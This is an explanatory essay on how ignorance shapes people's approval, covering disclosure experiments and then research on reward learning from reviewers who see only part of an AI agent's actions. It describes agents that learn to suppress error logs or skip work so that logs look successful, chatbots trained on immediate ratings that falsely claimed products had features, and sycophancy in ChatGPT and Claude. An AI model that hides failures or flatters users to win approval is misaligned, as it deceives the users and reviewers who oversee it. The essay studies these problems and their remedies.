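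Disclosure can make people more accepting too. Turow and colleagues describe another survey in which 59% were uncomfortable with websites tailoring content to their online activity. The survey then asked people to suppose that the websites explained how tailoring worked, offered choices, kept the data secure and did not share names or addresses. Most people under 63 now said they were comfortable. People's attitudes therefore depend on which facts they are given as well as on the wording.

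People may also be angry that a company hid a practice, even if they would have accepted it had it been open. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate anger at the secrecy from objections to the practice itself. They gave 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which somebody had shared their conversations. The researchers randomly varied who received the conversations, why, and whether the user had known about the collection. Participants rated how appropriate the sharing was from 0 to 100.

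The average rating was 37.6. Compared with asking for consent in advance, not informing the user lowered the rating by about 4 points. Informing the user without asking for consent made no detectable difference, and neither did using the conversations to train future AI models instead of to improve people's experience with AI. These users disliked most kinds of sharing, and disliked secret sharing only slightly more. But they were imagining the scenarios, and people may be angrier when they learn that a company really has hidden something from them. They also rated sharing with a hospital about the same as sharing with an insurance company, so some may not have paid close attention to the details after reading so many similar scenarios.

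### Randomised disclosure

An experiment can distinguish most of these explanations if researchers randomly decide who learns what. Everyone answers the same question about a practice, but one group first reads a neutral description of it while a control group reads something unrelated of the same length. A third group also learns that the company concealed the practice. The researchers check that people understood and believed what they read, and ask the question again some weeks later. With made-up figures, the results might be:

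| What the group reads | Accept the practice at once | Accept it two months later |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | 80% | 80% |
| A description of the practice | 45% | 50% |
| The same description, and that the company hid it | 30% | 48% |

Learning about the practice initially lowers acceptance by 35 points, and learning about the secrecy lowers it by another 15. After two months, the effect of the practice has shrunk only to 30 points, but the effect of the secrecy has shrunk to 2, so most of the anger about the secrecy has passed. Researchers who told everyone about both and measured attitudes on the same day would have found a 50-point drop and overstated the lasting change by 18 points.

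Researchers should randomly assign who is told about a practice, because people who already know about it may differ in other ways from those who don't. Random assignment should make the groups alike apart from what they read, and news that breaks during the study should affect all of them. It cannot guarantee neutral wording, but researchers can test two or three fair descriptions and see whether the results agree. They also have to track who drops out, since people upset by what they read may be more or less willing to answer a second survey.

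### Deliberative polls

People may need more than a paragraph of reading to form a considered view of a complicated subject. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had a good opportunity to consider an issue. Organisers survey a random sample of people and invite them to meet, usually for a weekend. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups with moderators, and question experts who disagree with one another. They then take the survey again.

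Fishkin and colleagues (2021) describe a large example in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* In September 2019, more than 500 American voters met in Texas to discuss five issues, including immigration. Before the event, 79% of the participating Republicans thought that undocumented immigrants should have to return to their home countries before applying to live and work in the US permanently. Afterwards, 40% did. A control group of more than 800 people answered the same surveys without attending, which helps rule out the news as the cause. In a later paper, Fishkin and colleagues found that participants' voting still differed from the control group's about a year after the event.

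This is a far larger change than Hopkins and colleagues found when they told people how many immigrants there were. A weekend of discussion gives people much more information than one number, and they can ask about whatever worries them. But they also meet strangers with different backgrounds, talk politely in front of a moderator and may want to agree with the group. The survey results alone cannot show which of these changed people's minds. People who agree to spend a weekend discussing politics may also be more open to persuasion than those who refuse.

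Deliberative polls are most useful for questions that involve trade-offs, such as how AI companies should be allowed to use people's conversations. A randomised survey is cheaper and shows more clearly how learning a single hidden fact changes people's attitudes.

### Statistical estimates of informed opinion

Researchers can also estimate informed opinion without telling anyone anything. They use an ordinary survey that measures both what people know and what they think, and compare well-informed people with less-informed people who are otherwise similar. Suppose that an app has equal numbers of users under and over 40, and that 20% of each age group know about its data sharing. A survey finds:

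| Age group | Accept the app, among those who don't know | Accept the app, among those who know |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 90% | 70% |
| Over 40 | 70% | 40% |

Actual acceptance is 75%. To estimate what it would be if everyone were informed, researchers assign each uninformed person the acceptance rate of informed people of the same age. This lowers the total to 55%. Real studies do this with a statistical model that includes many characteristics, such as income, education, race and sex.

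Larry Bartels applied this method to voting in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), using surveys from the six US presidential elections between 1972 and 1992. He used interviewers' ratings to measure how informed people were. On average, an individual's probability of voting for a candidate differed by about 10 percentage points from the estimate for a fully informed voter with the same characteristics. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but Bartels estimated that incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost 2 points better.

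Scott Althaus extended the approach to opinions on policy in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998) and a later book. He found that better information would change the balance of opinion on many questions, usually by less than 10 points, and that this was sometimes enough to reverse the majority.

Martin Gilens argued in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001) that such studies miss part of the effect of ignorance because they measure only general political knowledge. Someone can know who leads the Senate and still be wrong about crime or foreign aid. In his experiment, people told that the crime rate had been falling were less keen to spend more on prisons than people who were not told, and people told that foreign aid made up less than 1% of the federal budget were less keen to cut it. The facts had the largest effects on people with high general knowledge,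 whose views the earlier method would have treated as informed.

The method also assumes that informed and uninformed people with the same characteristics would think alike if they knew the same things. This assumption often fails for privacy. Someone who cares about privacy is more likely to look up what an app does, so her objection may be why she knows. But the people who minded most may have deleted the app when they found out, and a survey of its remaining users would miss them. Data from Turow and colleagues' 2015 survey would mislead us in the same way. Well-informed people were more likely to accept the supermarket's offer, so a simple version of the method would predict that telling everyone the facts would increase acceptance. The method would not show whether the extra acceptance was approval or resignation.

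For a practice that a company has successfully hidden, there are no informed users to compare with, and only an experiment can help.

### How many accepters would object?

In the experiment above, 80% of the control group accepted a practice, while 50% of the group that read the neutral description accepted it two months later. The 30-point difference is a net change, so more than 30% of people could change their minds when told about the practice. Some might change in the other direction, accepting the practice once they learned what it involved because they had suspected something worse.

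Let n be the number of people in every 100 who would accept the practice only if informed. The number who would accept it only if uninformed is then

80 − 50 + n = 30 + n.

Since only 20 people in 100 reject the practice when uninformed, n can be anything from 0 to 20. The two extremes look like this:

| Out of every 100 people | Fewest change their minds | Most change their minds |
|---|---|---|
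| Would accept either way | 50 | 30 |
| Would accept only if uninformed | 30 | 50 |
| Would accept only if informed | 0 | 20 |
| Would reject either way | 20 | 0 |

In both columns, 80 people accept when uninformed and 50 accept when informed, so the experiment cannot distinguish the two columns. Of the 80 uninformed accepters, between 30 and 50 (37.5% to 62.5%) would object once told. An AI system that counted all 80 as endorsing the practice would be wrong about at least 30, and the results would not show which ones.

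The experiment gives only a range because each person answers either with the information or without it, never both. More participants would make the 80% and 50% estimates more precise, but wouldn't show how many people would accept both with and without the information. With 1,000 people in each group, the 30-point difference has a sampling error of about 4 points either way, which adds to the uncertainty from the range.

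Researchers can narrow the range by assuming that telling people about the practice never makes anyone more willing to accept it. In that case, n is zero and exactly 37.5% of the uninformed accepters would object. The assumption is plausible for the secret sale of health records, but less so for a practice that many people suspect is worse than it really is.

Differences between groups of users can also narrow the range. Suppose that half of the people in the experiment use the app daily. All the daily users accept the practice when uninformed, and 70% accept it when informed. Among the others, the figures are 60% and 30%. The overall figures are still 80% and 50%, but no daily user can switch from rejecting to accepting, because none of them rejected the practice when uninformed. Out of every 100 people, exactly 15 daily users would switch from accepting to objecting, along with between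 15 and 30 of the others. The share of all uninformed accepters who would object if informed therefore falls within a narrower range, between 37.5% and about 56%.

Asking the same people before and after telling them what they are tolerating would show whether each person's answer changed, but the first answer may influence the second. Some people will stick to their first answer to seem consistent, and others will change it because they guess that the researcher expects them to. A study could ask everyone at the start, tell a randomly chosen half, and then ask everyone again. The half who were not told would show how often answers change for other reasons.

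## Learning from reviewers who see only part of the outcome

People who rate an AI model's work often see only some of what it did, because the model may search the web, run commands or edit files in the background. Its developer cannot run a disclosure experiment for every rating. It would be easier to collect ordinary ratings and have the learner correct them for what the reviewers missed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically when a learner can do this, and what goes wrong when it makes no correction.

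In their model, a reviewer sees a record of what an AI agent did, such as a log file. Several courses of events could have left the same record, so she forms a belief about what happened and judges the record by its expected value:

apparent value of a record o = sum over every s of B(s | o) × G(s),

where s is a possible course of events, B(s | o) is the probability she gives it after seeing the record, and G(s) is what it is really worth to her. When she compares two records, she usually prefers the one with the higher apparent value, and she makes mistakes according to the same kind of exponential formula that Jeon and colleagues use. Lang and colleagues call this an optimistic assumption, because real reviewers are less orderly.

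Standard RLHF leaves out B and treats each rating as a judgment of what actually happened. If a given course of events always leaves the same record, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns the apparent values. It then trains the agent to do whatever looks best to the reviewer.

### The empty log

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent has installed the programming language Python on a user's computer and can now add NumPy, a mathematics library. In their test, the NumPy installation works half the time. The reviewer gains 5 from a success and loses 1 from a failure.

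With default settings, the log records only errors, so neither a successful installation nor skipping NumPy leaves a trace. The agent can ask for a detailed log, which proves that the installation worked, but the reviewer dislikes reading it and values the success at only 4.

Suppose that a trusting reviewer is 90% sure that an empty log means success, and a suspicious one is only 10% sure. Leaving out the value of Python, which is the same throughout, the agent's three strategies compare like this:

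| Strategy | True value | Apparent value to the trusting reviewer | Apparent value to the suspicious reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install with default settings | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with a detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The best strategy is to install NumPy with default settings. But the trusting reviewer's ratings train the agent to skip the installation, because an empty log looks to her to be worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The suspicious reviewer's ratings train it to produce the detailed log that she does not want to read. The agent switches between these two strategies when the reviewer's trust in an empty log passes 30%.

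No level of trust would lead standard training to the best strategy here. Skipping NumPy always leaves an empty log, while the default installation leaves an empty log half the time and an error message the other half. Skipping therefore looks better however the reviewer interprets an empty log.

Reviewers cannot always solve the problem by rating more cleverly. Lang and colleagues describe an agent with three options, where the best usually looks exactly like a worse one but occasionally results in the third. If the reviewer rates their shared appearance highly, the agent learns the worse option because it always produces that appearance, and if she rates it low, the agent learns the third.

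### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure how wrong a reviewer is about a course of events with two quantities:

overestimation error = max(0, apparent value − true value)

underestimation error = max(0, true value − apparent value).

They average each error over everything that might happen when the agent follows a given strategy, then compare the strategy that training produces with one that is truly best.

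A strategy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the best strategy and has a higher average overestimation error. The definition covers strategies that score well by causing false beliefs, whatever the agent intends. A strategy shows overjustification if it is worth less than the best strategy and has a lower average underestimation error. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who has an hour a week with her advisor and spends all of it describing last week's work. The advisor is better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

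Their theorem covers cases where each course of events always leaves the same record. Suppose that standard training produces a strategy that is not truly best, although it looks better than one that is. Then it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from an equation that holds for any strategy:

average overestimation − average underestimation = apparent value − true value.

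The trained strategy looks better than the best strategy but is actually worse, so the right-hand side is larger for the trained strategy. The left-hand side must then be larger too, so the trained strategy must lead to more overestimation or less underestimation than the best strategy does.

For the trusting reviewer, the right-hand side is 1.75 − 2, or −0.25, for the best strategy and 4.5 for skipping NumPy. Skipping counts as both failures because it raises average overestimation from 0 to 4.5 and lowers average underestimation from 0.25 to 0. The name "overjustification" fits poorly here because the agent has justified nothing, and underestimation fell only because no successes remain for the reviewer to doubt. The name fits the suspicious reviewer's case better, because there the agent gives up 0.5 in true value to remove an underestimation of 2.25.

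The theorem does not work in reverse. Lang and colleagues give cases in which an agent's work looks better than it is, yet the agent is still doing the best thing available.

In another example, which involves a more familiar kind of deception, the agent has to install CUDA, software for running programs on Nvidia's graphics chips, and can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log does not mention CUDA, the agent may have skipped the installation or may have hidden a failed attempt. An open failure is worth -5 to the reviewer and a hidden one is worth -6. Standard training teaches the agent to suppress errors unless the reviewer thinks there is more than a 5/6 chance that a log with no mention of CUDA hides a failure.

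Making reviewers more suspicious solves the problem only if the CUDA installation has a good enough chance of success to be worth trying. Otherwise the agent should skip it, but to a suspicious reviewer, skipping looks like a cover-up. Training therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it has nothing to hide.

### Correcting for what the reviewer believed

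Lang and colleagues then give the learner the reviewer's beliefs, so that it can look for true values that would explain her ratings. In the NumPy example, it can work out what Python alone is worth by comparing a log in which Python installs and NumPy fails with one that shows only a failure. The trusting reviewer gives a log that is empty after the Python installation 4.5 points more than one that shows NumPy failing. She is 90% sure that the empty log means success, so the learner can calculate that a successful NumPy installation is worth 4.5 ÷ 0.9, or 5 points. The suspicious reviewer is only 10% sure and adds 0.5 points, so the learner gets the same value from 0.5 ÷ 0.1.

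They tested this on four cases with simulated reviewers, training each learner ten times and getting the same result every time:

| Case | Standard training | Training that uses the reviewer's beliefs | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, reviewer gives a hidden failure 50% | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors | Install openly |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, reviewer gives a hidden failure 90% | Installs openly | Skips CUDA | Skip CUDA |
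| NumPy, trusting reviewer | Skips NumPy | Installs with default settings | Install with default settings |
| NumPy, suspicious reviewer | Installs with a detailed log | Installs with default settings | Install with default settings |

The corrected learner found the best strategy in three cases and standard training found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute the success with CUDA to luck, because in both CUDA cases the ratings did not contain enough information to determine what the reviewer valued.

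### Two outcomes that look the same

A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose that a reviewer who sees this log thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. Both are worth 10 to her, so the log looks worth 10. But other values would lead her to rate it in the same way:

| Value of an open success | Value of a success with errors suppressed | Apparent value of the log | Strategy that follows if success has a 50% chance |
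|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (true) | 10 (true) | 10 | Install openly |
| 0 | 20 | 10 | Suppress errors |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | Install openly |

The ratings reveal only the average of the two values. A learner given an exact model of the reviewer's beliefs could still choose the middle row and teach the agent to hide errors.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let D(s) be the difference between the value that a learner gives to a course of events and its true value. Apart from a constant added to everything, which makes no difference to what the agent should do, the learner's values fit all possible ratings if and only if

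sum over every s of B(s | o) × D(s) = 0 for every record o.

D must also be a difference that could come from summing the values of individual steps. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such differences the ambiguity. In the middle row, D is −10 for an open success and +10 for one with errors suppressed, and 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0. More ratings would not help, because the theorem already assumes an unlimited number of them.

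Armstrong and Mindermann also show that the same behaviour can fit many different values, but their result allows people to make any kind of mistake. Lang and colleagues prove that ambiguity can remain even when the learner knows exactly how the reviewer forms beliefs and turns them into ratings.

Using the reviewer's beliefs can even lead a learner to a worse choice. Suppose that options A and B look the same to the reviewer and are each worth 1, while C looks different and is worth 2. Standard training correctly picks C. A learner that accounts for the reviewer's beliefs might infer that A is worth 5 and B is worth −3, which fits the ratings equally well if the reviewer thinks A and B are equally likely. It would then pick A. Lang and colleagues suggest studying learners that act cautiously when several sets of values fit the ratings, but they do not test one.

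The ambiguity can disappear if the reviewer's beliefs vary. In one of their examples, two hidden events look identical but differ in how soon something visible follows. A reviewer who knows this will give the events different probabilities after a short wait than after a long one. Suppose that after a short wait she thinks event A has an 80% chance and event B 20%, and she values the record at 6. After a long wait she gives each event 50% and values the record at 0. Either judgement alone would fit many pairs of values, but the only pair that fits both is 10 for A and −10 for B.

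### When the learner is slightly wrong about beliefs

No developer will know a reviewer's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ratings leave no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only limited errors in the inferred values:

error in values ≤ error in beliefs × size of the true values × a factor.

The factor depends on how well the reviewer's beliefs separate the possible outcomes. If the trusting NumPy reviewer is 90% sure that an empty log means success, but the learner thinks she is 85% sure, it puts the value of a success at about 5.3 instead of 5, and the agent still behaves correctly. If she is only 2% sure, an empty log adds 0.1 to her rating, and a learner that assumes 1% would put the value of a success at 10, twice the correct value. The bound doesn't apply to the CUDA examples, because they remain ambiguous even if the learner knows the reviewer's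 beliefs perfectly.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a related problem in which the learner itself sees only part of the situation and must estimate the rest. They prove a bound on the error in the learned values that separates error caused by too few comparisons from error caused by a wrong model of the situation. More comparisons reduce only the first. They also show that the learner's mistakes about the situation need not build up over time if the situation changes randomly enough for old mistakes to fade. They tested these results on synthetic data.

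### Beliefs about features

Nobody who reads a log with thousands of lines gives a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, think it more realistic that people judge outcomes by a limited number of features, such as whether a piece of code works and whether it is simple. In their theory,

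true value = sum over features of (actual strength × how much she likes the feature)

rating = sum over features of (strength she believes it has × how much she likes the feature).

They mention an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people thought it had grasped the ball and gave the hand good ratings. If the developers had known what these people believed, they could have treated the ratings as evidence that people like grasping, and rewarded the robot only for real grasps.

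A learner that knows the actual and believed features can sometimes infer what someone likes by solving a few equations. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child called Alice rates four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her four ratings are enough to work out how much she likes each feature. Three ratings would be enough if the learner already knew that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

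In another example, more relevant to hidden practices, a reviewer rates pieces of code, one of which works but contains a security vulnerability that she does not notice. If she notices no vulnerabilities in the other pieces either, her ratings contain no information about how she feels about them, and a learner could even conclude that she likes them.

Lang and Forré show that adding one more piece of code can solve this. The new piece has the same features as the one with the hidden vulnerability, but this time she notices the vulnerability. Suppose she values working code at 3 and a vulnerability at −10. She rates the first piece 3 and the new one −7. From the difference, the learner can infer that she would have rated the first piece −7 if she had noticed its vulnerability, which she still hasn't.

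More generally, Lang and Forré prove that no ambiguity remains if the actual features of every possible outcome are a weighted combination of the features the reviewer believes she has seen. She can be wrong about many outcomes as long as her beliefs cover enough different combinations of features.

A developer would also need to know which features the reviewer uses. Lang and Forré relax this requirement with a "covering model", which can reproduce any true values and ratings that the correct belief model could produce. If the ratings leave no ambiguity under the covering model, a learner can use it to find the right values without knowing the reviewer's real features.

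Covering models leave at least as much ambiguity as the correct model, and sometimes more. In one example, a reviewer watches a hand press a button on a two-by-two grid, but she sees the grid from below and cannot tell the upper row from the lower one. Her ratings can never rule out the possibility that she likes some presses in the upper row and dislikes their mirror images in the lower row. The ambiguity disappears if the learner assumes that she does not care which way round the scene is. That assumption is safe for buttons, but a similar assumption about what people don't mind a company doing with their health records would be harder to justify.

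Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from large pretrained AI models, which may already represent most of the concepts people use. They cite research that found human-understandable concepts in simple combinations of a language model's internal signals. They describe their proposal as preliminary.

### What real reviewers would add

Lang and colleagues used simulated reviewers and Lang and Forré ran no experiments, so neither paper shows that a learner can correct the ratings of real people. Real reviewers may not have stable beliefs about events that a log doesn't show, and those beliefs may change as they get used to a system. Reviewers also differ, whereas Lang and colleagues assume a single reviewer with fixed values.

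They also leave out AI systems that tell reviewers what happened. In their example, a system manages someone's investments and falsely assures her that they are growing. This omission matters for chatbots because every answer can influence what a reviewer believes. A belief model for a chatbot's users would have to predict how much they trust the chatbot's answers.

A direct test would ask people to rate an agent's logs and report what they think happened. Researchers would use the ratings and reports to estimate what the people value, then show them what really happened and ask for new ratings. If the estimates predicted the new ratings much better than the original ratings did, the method would be worth using. As in an experiment on disclosure, a control group should give second ratings without learning anything new.

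### When to correct and when to tell

The shopper wants a $5 discount on a shirt that may have come from a sweatshop. If she tells a learner how likely she thinks that is, the learner can work out how much she would mind if it were true. Asking people what they believe can therefore sometimes replace telling them the facts, although the question may make them suspicious.

This fails for a Flo user who trusted the privacy policy. She thought there was no chance that Flo shared her data, so her ratings of the app contain no information about how much she would mind the sharing.

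Her ratings of other apps might still help, as the reviewer's rating of the visibly vulnerable code did. If she gave low ratings to apps that openly share health data, a learner could predict that she would object to Flo's sharing too. This assumes that she would mind Flo's sharing as much as theirs, which may be wrong if she trusts some companies more than others.

Ratings can therefore correct for ignorance about a particular case if the person recognises the same thing elsewhere, or if the learner knows how strongly she suspected it, but they cannot correct for ignorance of a whole kind of practice. They also cannot separate two outcomes that she always confuses in the same proportions, unless her views of other outcomes determine the value of one of them. In these cases, somebody has to give her new information.

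A small amount of information may be enough. If the CUDA log included a line stating whether the agent had suppressed errors, the reviewer could rate the two kinds of success separately. She may not need to see each outcome, either. Lang and colleagues prove that a perfectly rational reviewer who knows the agent's strategy would give correct ratings on average even if she saw no logs. A reviewer who knew that the agent always skipped NumPy, for instance, would not mistake an empty log for a success. Similarly, Flo could have told its users in one sentence what the app sent to Facebook, without notifying them each time.

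A learner can correct a rating for a hidden vulnerability only if it knows that the vulnerability exists and that the reviewer missed it. If the reviewer is still available, the learner's developer could tell her about the vulnerability instead. Correction is more useful for ratings that people gave in the past, and for systems with too many reviewers to inform one by one.

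## What training on users' approval has done to models

Shoppers usually rate an assistant before they know whether the product does what they need. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained some small chatbots on such ratings and others on hindsight feedback, which people give after they have seen how things turned out.

The chatbots advised simulated customers on products, restaurants or online courses. In the shop, a customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot could see each product's price and eight features, some of them unspecified, but the customer had to ask about the features. Liang and colleagues scored the result for the customer, which they call true utility, as follows:

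- 0 if she bought nothing
- −1 if the product did not meet her requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest product that met it, divided by the price she paid.

A customer who pays $1,500 when a $1,000 television would have done therefore scores 0.67.

A larger language model played the customers. It compared pairs of conversations and picked the one with better service, either straight after the customer's decision or after a simulation had shown whether the product met her requirement. Each chatbot learned from 10,000 such comparisons. The results for one of them, Llama-2-7B, were as follows, with both scores running from −1 to 1:

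| Training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The same, with the chatbot's own smaller model simulating the outcome | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. In one example, a shop had no televisions with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two had it, while the one trained on hindsight told the customer that none did. The effect also appeared outside shopping, on a question-answering test for invented facts, where Llama-3-8B scored 41% before this training, 38% after training on immediate ratings and 52% after training on hindsight.

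### Why the simulation must ignore what the adviser said

A customer's immediate rating depends on what she expects to happen, just as the rating of a log depended on what Lang and colleagues' reviewer thought had happened. A chatbot can raise the rating by changing her expectations. Hindsight feedback replaces those expectations with a simulation. Liang and colleagues propose leaving the conversation out of the simulator's instructions so that the chatbot cannot influence the simulation in the same way. The instructions must still include what the customer bought, since that determines what happens to her.

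Suppose a television lacks 8K, but an imperfect simulator wrongly treats it as having 8K 20% of the time. If the simulator uses only the product's details, that rate stays at 20% whatever the chatbot claimed, so lying does not improve the simulated outcome. If the simulator also uses the conversation and relies on the chatbot's claims, a false claim might raise the rate to 90%, and training would reward the lie again. A mediocre simulator can therefore be good enough if its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said, as in the last row of the table.

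But independence doesn't remove every error. If the simulator always overrates one brand, a chatbot can learn to recommend that brand without saying anything false. The simulator also has to show the outcome that matters. A simulated Flo user who receives her period predictions but never learns that the app shared her data with Facebook would give the same rating in hindsight as she did before.

Some outcomes also take a long time to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that if a reviewer sees N steps ahead, her comparison of two strategies is wrong by at most

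γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) ÷ (1 − γ),

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before it. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range over one point per step, the error could be as large as 3.1 points after 10 steps but less than 0.05 after 50. A return policy of 30 days is long enough to judge a television, but probably not to judge a course that promises a better career.

### Two hundred shoppers

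Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight, with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Ten people used each version in each scenario. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

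| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to return the product | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have thought the two chatbots were about equally good. Participants accepted the worse one because they didn't know one specific fact, and their rating fell by more than a point when they learned it.

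When the chatbot was honest, users' first ratings were also better evidence of how well they did. Among people who used the version trained on hindsight, those who were more satisfied at first tended to do better. Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship for the other version. How useful approval is as evidence therefore depends partly on the model being rated.

In this study, the missing fact was unusually easy to supply. The researchers assigned the requirements and had each chatbot generate its replies in advance, and nobody had to keep using a bad television. People who bought nothing got no new information, so they would not have known if the chatbot had talked them out of a suitable product. The models were trained with simulated judges and were far smaller than commercial chatbots. Larger models may know more about the products, but they may also sound more convincing.

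### What Claude's users approve of

Evidence from a commercial chatbot comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, some of whom work at Anthropic. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it in one week of December 2025, and looked for three risks:

1. Claude might distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming that strangers are conspiring against her.
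2. It might replace her value judgements, for example by telling her that her partner is a bad person.
3. It might take over her actions, for example by writing every message she sends to someone she is dating.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk to beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and each of the others appeared in between 0.01% and 0.1%. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk to beliefs. Including moderate cases, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least one of the three risks, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

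Sharma and colleagues studied what users thought of such conversations using a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings such conversations received with the average for all rated conversations. They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

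| What Claude might distort | Conversations with a moderate or severe risk | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The right-hand column resembles the shoppers' second ratings. Users who had adopted a false belief mostly did not know it was false and remained pleased. Some who had sent messages Claude had written saw them go badly and wrote things like "it wasn't me". However, Sharma and colleagues often identified the second and third kinds of harm by users' expressions of regret, so low ratings are partly built into those categories. Users who regretted a message but never returned to mention it would not be counted in them.

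The ratings have other weaknesses. Each covers a whole conversation, users choose whether to give one, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. The ratings are enough to show that users did not generally mark these conversations down, but not that users liked them because of the risky part.

A user with a false belief does not know that she is wrong. In the other two cases, it is less clear what the user does not know. A woman who types "tell me what to say" knows that she is handing over the decision. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they do not consider deference harmful in itself. Someone who writes clumsy messages may sensibly want help with a difficult one. But she may not know how the message will sound to the recipient, or how much Claude's advice depends on having heard only her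 side. Asking her to rate the advice again a week later would help to show whether she approved of it only because she did not know these things.

A developer can also collect such ratings without passing on all of their bias. Preference models score answers during training, and Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 prompts meant to elicit answers that take over a user's judgement, kept the 360 most likely to succeed, generated 32 answers to each, and selected answers by their scores. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not much change the share of answers that took over the user's judgement.

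### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave users' approval more influence over training in an update to its GPT-4o model, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter users and agree with them regardless of merit. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also encouraged anger and impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

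OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode does not show how much the ratings alone contributed to the sycophancy.

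Approval misled OpenAI again when it decided whether to release the update. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and the company's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm this. It released the update because of users' positive signals, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

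Users in the trial could see that ChatGPT was being nice to them, but not whether it was just as nice to people with worse ideas. Without that comparison, praise for a business plan looks like evidence that the plan is good. The expert testers spent a lot of time with each new model and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave, so they were better placed to notice a change. Still, some users may have recognised the flattery and enjoyed it, and the trial recorded only that they liked the model. OpenAI had not told the public about the change in behaviour because it expected the update to be subtle.

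### Whether people recognise flattery

Researchers have since run several experiments to find out what users of sycophantic chatbots know. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or found fault with them. Those whose chatbot took their side rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they described the chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the other group.

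This suggests that many of them lacked an important fact, since they had asked for an outside opinion and thought they were getting one. The size of the preference is harder to interpret because the second chatbot had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The experiment therefore compared a chatbot biased towards the user with one biased against them. People might have liked a balanced chatbot as much as the one that took their side.

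If users' approval of a sycophantic chatbot depends on their not knowing it is sycophantic, a warning should reduce that approval. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people, who each discussed a conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The banner lowered their trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and their willingness to use it again by 0.15. It did not detectably change how understood they felt or how right they thought they had been in the conflict.

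These effects are small, so most of the approval remained despite the warning. But participants read in the banner only that the chatbot "may" agree, when the researchers had told it to side with every user. A participant could believe the warning and still think that she was in the right this time.

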